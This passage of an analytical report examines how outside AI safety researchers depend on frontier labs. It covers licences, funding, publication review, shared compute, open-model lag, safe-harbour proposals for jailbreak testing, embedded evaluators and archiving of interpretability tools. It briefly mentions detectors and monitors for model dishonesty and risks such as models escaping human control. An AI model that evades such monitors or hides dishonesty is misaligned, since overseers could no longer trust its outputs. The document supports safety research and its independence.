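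| Circuit-tracing library | Anthropic's help | Immediately | The code and its outside maintainers |

The "how fast" column shows what a lab could do, which is often much worse than what labs have actually done. For example, OpenAI could have ended Codex access on the Thursday, but it gave researchers more time after they complained.

Licences also affect whether researchers can keep using what they have downloaded. Gemma 3's terms of use let Google terminate the licence of a user who breaks them, and that user must then delete every copy. Google can't use them to end the licence of a researcher who follows the terms just because Google has changed its research plans. Jailbreak researchers have more reason to worry, since the prohibited uses include attempts to get around safety filters.

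The first Gemma Scope has a more permissive licence, and Google can't revoke the rights of users who comply with it. The circuit-tracing library has the MIT licence, which lets people change and redistribute the code and has no termination clause. But Gemma's SAEs are useless without Gemma, so for anyone using both, continued access depends on the stricter terms.

Google would struggle to find and delete every copy of a popular model. A researcher should still save the exact files she uses so that she can continue her project if Google removes the official downloads. A colleague who wanted to check her work would then have to find another copy.

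### Tools that age

An artifact that nobody can revoke may still become less useful every year. Gemma Scope 2, for instance, doesn't work on Gemma 4, so it could become outdated simply because Google DeepMind moved on to other work.

The behaviour researchers want to study also changes. In its December post, Google DeepMind's team said that most interpretability techniques struggle with large models, long written reasoning and agents in complicated settings. An old tool suite can still work well for studying how Gemma 3 recognises a famous name, even as fewer safety researchers need the answer.

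Old tools keep some value because a fixed model with a fixed set of SAEs is good for repeating experiments. They also give the researcher with the dishonesty detector an early point of comparison, but not the newer models she wants to compare against it.

OpenAI Gym is a useful precedent. OpenAI released this software in 2016 to provide standard test environments for reinforcement learning, and it became very widely used. OpenAI later did less work on it, and outside maintainers took over in 2021. In 2022 they moved development to a new version called Gymnasium, under the nonprofit Farama Foundation. Researchers could keep using much the same code, and the maintainers could fix faults and support new software without asking OpenAI.

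The circuit-tracing library has already made a similar move, from Anthropic to Decode Research. Gemma Scope would be much harder to hand over. Volunteers can repair code a little at a time, but a new maintainer would also need the chips and storage to train SAEs for each new family of models.

### Could automated researchers replace outside ones?

A lab might also want less outside help if its own models did more of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This is weak evidence that a lab could do without fellows or university partners, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, people still supervised the work, and the figures cover AI research in general rather than exploratory safety questions. If the trend continues, the projects most at risk are probably those in which a fellow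 spends four months carrying out an idea a mentor has already worked out. Slower research might benefit. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggested counting a line of research as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. With cheaper labour, a lab could keep more such projects going itself, provided it was willing to give them the computing power.

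## Does dependence on a lab shape what outsiders study and publish?

A lab can also influence outside research without withdrawing its support. It decides which topics to fund and which of its models and tools outsiders can use cheaply. It may have the right to review papers before publication. Researchers who hope for a job or deeper access also have a reason not to annoy the lab, even if nobody there has asked anything of them.

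### Which topics get funded

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), an early and deliberately provocative statement of the concern, compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, American tobacco companies paid for outside research through a council they had set up. Much of it was good science, but most of the money went to projects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Even if every study the council paid for had been honest, the companies would still have steered researchers away from the health risks of smoking.

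A milder version could affect the researcher with the dishonesty detector. Anthropic gives credits for research on safety topics it considers high priority. If she expects its reviewers to prefer a tool for monitoring Claude to a study of how often Claude's false answers mislead customers, she will probably propose the tool and never submit the study, so Anthropic wouldn't have to reject it.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of tenure-track computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could trace it for 33 people who had published on AI ethics, and 19 of them (58%) had received money directly from a big technology company. All but one of the 33 had some financial tie to such a company if graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, are counted. Another 16 ethics researchers had published too little about their funding to be classified.

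These numbers measure how common the ties were, but they are weak evidence of influence. Of all 83 AI researchers whose funding the study could trace, 48 (also 58%) had received money directly from companies, so companies don't seem to have singled out those who wrote about ethics. The study also didn't compare what academics with and without company money wrote. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies meant to distort research, but they argue that funding can distort it anyway, because academics who need grants adjust their proposals to suit funders.

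Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the topics that companies and universities study in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities.

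They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once a model is in use. They split each paper's credit among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. The percentages below are their counts divided by each group's total output on generative AI.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
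| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Companies gave twice as large a share of their papers to false statements and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and a much smaller share to misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is roughly what one would expect from commercial incentives. But the counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Strauss and colleagues also attribute the companies' priorities partly to a sincere concern with existential risk.

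None of the company or university papers on behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026), a more recent review of what companies and AI conferences prioritise, still calls addiction an overlooked risk. If academics neglect a topic as much as companies do, working for a lab can't be the whole reason.

Strauss and colleagues compared employers, not funders, which is the main limitation for judging the effect of lab support. They would count a Berkeley paper funded by OpenAI as university work. Labs might fund outside research on the topics they favour internally, which would widen the gaps, or on the topics they neglect. OpenAI at least claims to want the second. It called for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" when it announced its grant to The Alignment Project.

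The most detailed recent study of funding and research topics, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), traced the ties of 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft through funding, employment and joint papers. Of 295 papers in leading journals, 49% had at least one author with a recent tie. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by a company's own product.

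Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether company support changed what researchers studied or whether companies picked people who already studied agreeable topics. If companies picked such people, no individual researcher has compromised, but the field still shifts toward the favoured topics, because the researchers who study them have more money, publish more and train more students. All of these studies are descriptive or correlational, and none measures how a safety researcher's topics change after a lab starts paying her.

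### What free tools make cheap

Free tools influence research by making some questions cheaper than others. Suppose the researcher can either test whether SAE features reveal dishonesty or study how dishonesty develops while a model is being trained. She considers the training question three times as valuable, but it would take her ten months. Testing SAE features would take twelve months if she had to train the SAEs herself, and two if she could download them. If she picks the project with the most value per month, the comparison is:

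- Training question: 3 / 10 = 0.3
- SAE question without free tools: 1 / 12 ≈ 0.08
- SAE question with free tools: 1 / 2 = 0.5

The free tools change which question she studies, and she may well be right to switch, since she can now answer a useful question in two months. But when many researchers make the same choice, the field gets a tenth test of SAE features, which is worth much less than the first, and still nobody has studied the training question.

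Credits also shape what an outside researcher studies. OpenAI's credits pay only for its own models, so a comparison with Google's models costs her extra. OpenAI's suggested topics include how models work mechanistically, but the credits don't let her read activations, so she will probably study outputs instead. A study that follows models over several years is also harder to do on credits. Anthropic offers some retired models in special cases, but outside its credit programme and at the standard price.

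In 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and said they had put a lot of energy into the method themselves. They reasoned that such a large investment made most sense while SAEs might still transform the rest of interpretability, which they now thought less likely. They didn't blame free tools, and researchers were already training SAEs before Gemma Scope existed. Excitement about early results could explain the investment just as well.

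There is some direct evidence that free tools affect which models people study. Cywiński and colleagues chose the models for their secret-keeping study partly because public SAEs existed for them. But they could have asked the same question about other models, so this is weaker evidence that tools change which questions people ask. The eight 2026 papers that used Gemma Scope or the circuit-tracing library are more suggestive, since half of them mainly study the tools themselves. The tools do need checking, but that takes time researchers could have spent studying models.

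*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the share of safety papers on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and controlling models grew. This suggests that free interpretability tools are not taking over safety research as a whole, but it is only a rough check, because SAEs could have taken up more of interpretability research even as interpretability's share of safety research shrank. The 2020 figure is also uncertain. *Whose Safety?* warns that shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and 55.9% is what 19 papers out of 34 would give.

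A better test would compare models that have a public suite of SAEs with models that don't, before and after the release. Suppose questions that suit SAEs rose from 10% to 40% of interpretability papers on the models with a suite, and from 10% to 25% on the others. The extra rise would be

(40 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 15 percentage points

Even this could mislead, because someone who already wanted to use SAEs would choose a model that had them. Following the same researchers over time and asking which projects they had dropped would help. A lab could test the effect of credits with a randomized experiment. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, so it could hold a lottery among those that pass review, then check two years later whether the winners and losers were studying different things.

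### Who has to approve a paper

OpenAI doesn't ask to see papers by researchers who use its credits. But a co-author who works at a lab usually needs the lab's permission to publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations teams on certain topics. An academic who writes a paper with one of those scientists may have to accept the resulting edits or take the scientist's name off it.

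Labs may also hold back research for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reporting that the company might be publishing less on purpose. They write that academic partnerships typically require a company's approval before publication, but give no data on how often companies delay or refuse approval.

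The clearest documented cases of a lab reviewing outside work before publication involve METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the public report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR.

METR's earlier report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. Readers have to take his word for the effect of the cuts, but they do know that METR made them. METR judged the risks it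 had examined to be low in both reports, so neither case shows how OpenAI would respond to an alarming conclusion.

In both cases a company reviewed and trimmed a report, but neither is evidence that a lab suppressed or delayed an outsider's safety finding. The evidence above includes no documented case of that, though none of it comes from a systematic search. A researcher who gave up a paper under a confidentiality agreement might not be free to talk about it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists retaliation against researchers among the ways AI companies have resisted regulation. That is a reason to keep looking, but retaliating against researchers to resist regulation is different from blocking a safety paper.

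### Hopes of a job or better access

Suppose the detector shows that a lab's newest model gives more dishonest answers than the previous one. The researcher plans to apply for a job at the lab next year, so she chooses a milder title for her paper or moves the study to another company's open-weight model. This can happen without anyone at the lab threatening her or knowing that she exists.

Many researchers have reason to think about such jobs. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. Anthropic has hired more than 35% of its past fellows. But these figures don't show that anyone softened a result to get hired.

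Industry-funded papers also tend to be cited more. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may pick researchers who would have been highly cited anyway. Still, a doctoral student who sees this difference has another reason to stay on good terms with a lab.

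Hopes of access could have the same effect as hopes of a job. The process for exempting a researcher from Anthropic's usage policy starts with an employee who already works with them, so a jailbreak researcher has good reason to keep that employee happy. METR similarly depends on companies choosing to let it test unreleased models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, raises the worry that an evaluator could lose future access because of critical findings. The incentive is real, but the article doesn't show that METR has ever given in to it.

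The incentive may sometimes work the other way, because a lab that wants good safety researchers has reason to hire people who find serious problems. Anthropic later hired Alex Cloud, whose owl study had exposed a weakness in a common industrial practice.

Readers can discount for an interest only if they know about it, and often they don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 42% of the social media papers whose authors had declared no competing interests had recent company ties. Researchers disagree about whether special access to data counts as an interest, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes a good, specific disclosure, in which three contributors state that they worked for a company that sells testing services to frontier labs and that several of the paper's recommendations could expand the company's market.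 But a researcher who only hopes for a job has no contract or payment to declare.

### What the support makes possible

Labs have also helped outsiders publish results unfavorable to the labs' own methods. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was senior author on the critical study of SAE probes by Kantamneni and colleagues. This counts strongly against the idea that labs support only flattering research. But Google doesn't sell SAEs, so it loses few customers when a study finds that linear probes work better. A harder test would be a lab paying for a study that led it to delay one of its own commercial models.

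It also matters what the researcher would do without the support, because the realistic alternative to a study with a conflict of interest may be no study. OpenAI says it is especially interested in giving credits to people with limited money and institutional backing, who would have the most trouble replacing them. Abdalla and Abdalla worry about company money, but they concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems that they protect as trade secrets.

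Shared tools also make results easier to check. Kantamneni and colleagues could check Google DeepMind's public SAEs but not Anthropic's private dataset. Sharing can also spread mistakes. The circuit-tracing library miscalculated the error nodes in everyone's graphs of Gemma 3. If each group had written its own private tool, the same mistake would have affected fewer people, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding it.

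## What would let the work continue without the labs' goodwill?

Goodwill here means a lab's willingness to keep supplying what it has no legal duty to supply. To study her detector for three years without that goodwill, the researcher would need a model she can look inside, computers to run it on, a salary, and permission to publish. No single remedy provides all four. Some replace the lab as supplier, and others would hold it to its promises.

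### Experiments on shared computers

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) could replace the computing power that labs provide. It is a service run from Northeastern University that keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets researchers experiment on the models' internals from a laptop.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the gap NDIF is meant to fill. The researchers looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. Much better open models existed by then, but they were hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over several machines.

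An experiment on NDIF works like this:

1. The researcher writes code with a free library called NNsight, naming the points in the model where she wants to read or change an activation.
2. NNsight turns her code into an "intervention graph", a record of her operations and where they connect to the model's own computation, without running it yet.
3. She sends the graph to NDIF. The server carries out her operations while the model runs, then returns only the values she asked to save.

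In one example from the paper, the code sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a high value at the end of the prompt "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's output, so it may write "lie" where it would have written "truth". The researcher could try this on a small model at home and then run almost the same code on a much larger one. However, she can't change an early layer using a value from a later layer in the same run, because the later value would depend on the change.

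Research groups can afford to run large models if they share them. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, so it needs at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. Ten groups would need at least 110 GPUs to run their own copies but could share one copy on eleven, though they would sometimes have to wait for their results.

NDIF has $9 million in funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to Granted AI, a grant-search site. The service is open and free to researchers, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and uses an NSF-funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In April 2026, the available models included Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and NDIF offered to load others on request, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The researcher could train her probe on the Llama model, which is 15 times the size of the largest Gemma 3.

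With NDIF, researchers don't need a lab to pay for computing, but they still need its models, because NDIF can only host weights that a company has published. NDIF's own future also depends on the NSF. The same design could in principle work for closed models, since users never receive the weights, but a company would have to install it.

Ordinary national computing programmes also help. The US National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in 2024, gives academics computing time and made safe and trustworthy AI one of its early priorities. But supercomputing centres typically provide only the machines, so researchers have to load and manage the model themselves. This can be most of the work in a study of a 405-billion-parameter model, though it is manageable with a 27-billion-parameter one.

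### Models with public training data

Open weights alone don't show a researcher what a model was trained on. For its OLMo models, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the training data along with the weights, the training code, and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

With these she could check whether her test questions were in the training data, and see when the model began to give false answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Free tools can draw researchers towards a neglected question as well as away from it. In the earlier comparison of her two projects, they made the SAE question the better choice, at 0.5 per month. If downloading checkpoints cuts the training question from ten months to four, its value rises to 3 / 4 = 0.75 per month, which would make it the better choice instead.

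OLMo costs far more than NDIF because it involves training models. In August 2025 the NSF promised the Allen Institute for AI $75 million for open models, and Nvidia promised $77 million. The funding reduces dependence on frontier labs but adds dependence on a chip supplier. The Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, are also modest in size, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so researchers can't get both public training data and frontier-level ability in one model.

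### How much does a four-month lag matter?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The open models scored an average of 8 points lower on Epoch's index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

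The four-month lag is based on a fairly generous test. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the random resamplings of their benchmark scores. If its estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

Epoch also gives two reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Interconnects, a newsletter, adds that comparisons like Epoch's use simple standard setups and leave out the coding tools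 that models are trained to work with.

Even an eight-month delay isn't much in a three-year project. The researcher could test her detector on each new generation of open models and get her answers somewhat later than a lab would. But for someone advising on whether to release a model next month, a four-month delay could mean that the model she studied is older than the one she has to assess.

The lag between open and closed models is measured by scores, but two models with equal scores can work differently inside. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes in a way that Hanna and Ameisen didn't find in the Qwen3 models they tested. A lab may also have trained its model against its own detectors, or on data that taught it to recognise tests. If dishonesty depends mostly on that kind of training, an open model may never behave like the closed one, however long researchers wait.

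She may also be much more than four months behind if she wants good tools. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after Gemma 3, and by November 2026 Gemma 3 was 20 months old. NDIF's example models were also old by then. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the gpt-oss model NDIF listed, scores about 141 on Epoch's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about 152.

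Open models also depend on their developers' goodwill, though those developers are often companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Meta and Alibaba had both published the weights of major models, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface. Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese company, could also withhold the weights of their next models. Researchers would still have the old weights, but those models would fall further behind the newest ones.

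### Funds with many donors

A pooled fund takes money from several donors and gives it out through one process, so a researcher doesn't depend on any one of them. The two best-known safety funds with money from frontier labs look like this:

| | The Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over £27 million | Over $10 million |
| Manager | UK AISI, a government body | Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
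| AI companies among the donors | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| Other donors | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropies and investors | Philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences |
| Share from frontier labs | About 21% from OpenAI, the rest undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The Alignment Project has a £27 million fund and chose 60 projects. If they use all the money, the average grant is £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 grants. OpenAI's is the only company contribution with a published figure. Without it, the fund would be smaller but could easily continue.

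The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its reviewers do most of the selection for the Alignment Project. UK AISI reports that it shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires the final panel to be independent of the staff who helped.

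The same guidance lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, so a future donor could still favour its own interests. OpenAI joined after the vetting and says it had no influence on it. The project's advisers, who guide its research focus according to the UK AI Security Institute, include Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also reported that Anthropic was providing computing. None of this shows that a lab influenced a grant, and the economics and physics projects among the winners suggest that exploratory work did well.

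The bigger problem is that there may not be another round. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 projects, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, the institute was saying in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants. A government can change its plans just as a lab can, and researchers who had waited for the summer round would have had to look elsewhere.

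One of UK AISI's other schemes, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project. UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks applicants to propose research that wouldn't happen without the money. The funder is trying to establish the hardest of the three claims behind the outlet reading, but applicants have an obvious reason to say their research depends on the grant.

The AI Safety Fund seems to be moving away from exploration. It gave 11 groups more than $5 million in its latest round, and the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An open question, such as whether detectors keep working over several generations of models, would be hard to describe that way. The labs that founded the Forum decide together what the fund is for, so having four of them as donors protects a grant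 if one company changes its mind, but not if they all prefer other kinds of research.

### A right to test

Even if jailbreak researchers have funding, a company can suspend their accounts for doing the research, and its terms leave them unsure whether it might sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith safety research.

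The legal promise is that the company won't sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The technical promise is that it won't suspend their accounts for that research. A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker by reading prompts, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that an outside body, such as a university, could vet the researchers, or that the company could offer an independently reviewed appeal.

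This would be cheap compared with training a model, though somebody would have to pay for the vetting, and an attacker might occasionally get through. It would help most by making researchers less dependent on personal contacts, since a jailbreak researcher currently needs a friendly Anthropic employee to seek an exemption for her. It wouldn't give anyone deeper access, and a company could still retire the model she was testing. The labs have mostly not adopted it, though OpenAI does let suspended researchers appeal.

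The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a model could pose systemic risks, such as helping to make weapons or escaping human control, signatories promise to have independent outsiders evaluate it before release. They can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched and can't find anyone qualified.

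After release, signatories also promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises provide a kind of safe harbour, and fellows and co-authors would benefit from the same deadline.

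But the code protects only evaluators a company has accepted, and only for work on systemic risks. It also doesn't define "adequate" access, so a company could comply by providing rather little. The researcher might qualify if she offered to measure how often a new model deceives people in dangerous ways, but probably not if she proposed a three-year study of whether her detector keeps working.

### Evaluators inside the labs

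In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies have since begun doing so.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and the internal tools Anthropic's risk teams use. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

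METR's right to publish is unusually strong. Anthropic can't veto a report and can only demand redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval before they publish.

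OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who writes regularly about the labs, calls the groups credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He thinks it plausibly meets the weaker commitment in the accord several AI companies signed at the White House in September.

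These agreements improve on a few days of black-box testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An evaluator who sees only the finished model will miss them. Earlier in 2026, four companies let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

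They do very little for exploratory research, because an evaluator's job differs from an exploratory researcher's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Suppose Anthropic claimed that its monitor catches 95% of Claude's dishonest answers. METR could test that on the current model, report that the figure was 80%, and be finished. An exploratory researcher wants to know what the monitor is detecting and whether that signal will still be there in two years. She has no claim to check, and might follow a strange activation for a month and end up with a different question.

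The practical terms also suit her badly. Only a handful of people have access, and their employers chose them to assess risk. Anthropic withholds architectural details that an interpretability researcher would often want. More goodwill wouldn't remove these limits, because a company that gave the same access to hundreds of doctoral students would struggle to keep anything secret.

She could still benefit indirectly. An evaluator who saw a new kind of dishonesty in an unreleased model could describe it in a public report, and she could then look for it in an open model. She could also ask METR to run her finished detector inside Anthropic, if METR had the time and Anthropic agreed.

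### What to put in the contract

Outsiders could make existing support more secure by getting a few terms in writing before they start.

OpenAI gave Codex users three days' notice before retiring a model. Anthropic now promises customers at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and in November 2025 it committed to keeping those models' weights for as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights only helps researchers if someone runs them. The researcher most needs a period when the old and new models are both available, so that she can put the same questions to each in the same week. If her detector then does worse on the new model, she knows that nothing in her setup has changed. For 1,000 short questions at GPT-6 Astra's prices, that comparison would cost her about $15 per model. The company would bear the larger cost of keeping an old model on its servers, but could reduce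 it by running the model only a few days a month.

Funding for several years, paid in advance, would help the work continue without the labs' goodwill. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears and requires milestone reports. A large university can cover its expenses until it is paid, but a small nonprofit may not be able to. A funder has good reason to pay this way, since it can stop a project that isn't being done, but monthly milestones also make it awkward to spend two months on an idea that fails. Paying a year ahead and giving a year's notice before stopping would be a reasonable compromise, because a student could then at least finish a thesis chapter.

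A contractual right to publish would help, and Anthropic has already agreed to one with METR. With the same clause in a fellow's contract, Anthropic could redact defined secrets but could not block an awkward result. Anthropic should give up very little when the fellow works on an open-weight model, because there would be few secrets to redact.

**A licence the lab can't revoke** would let the work continue without the lab's goodwill. The circuit-tracing library has one, but the licence for the Gemma 3 models falls slightly short of this. A permissive licence gives the lab somewhat less control over misuse, so it is much easier to ask for one for analysis tools than for a powerful model.

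These terms only help a researcher who already has an offer of support from a lab, and a student with one offer isn't in a strong position to negotiate. A university's grants office, or an organisation like Constellation that handles many fellows, would have a better chance of getting the same terms for everyone.

### Keeping a second copy

The last weak point is Hugging Face, the website where people download the Gemma Scope weights. It hosts more than three million models. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion.

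Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face hasn't closed yet. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date, and Hale's *The planets aligned* (2026) notes that the deal needs regulators' approval. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) expects antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe to examine the deal, and expects approval to be harder to get in Europe.

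Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and won't require Nvidia's chips. He has a commercial reason to keep that promise, since people who download open models usually need chips to run them. Nothing suggests that Gemma Scope is at risk. But a promise in a blog post still depends on goodwill, and researchers would be relying on a company that had no part in making the tools and has no particular interest in them.

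Protecting against the loss of the original files would cost little. Users of Gemma Scope 2 need only the finished tools, not the data used to make them. At four bytes for each of its roughly one trillion parameters, the suite takes up a little over 4 terabytes, so it fits on a single 20-terabyte hard drive with room for every Gemma 3 model. A few university libraries could each keep a copy and publish a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file is altered) so that researchers could confirm they all had the same version. The libraries would need to check that the licences let them share the files, and the copies would have to be made before the originals disappeared.
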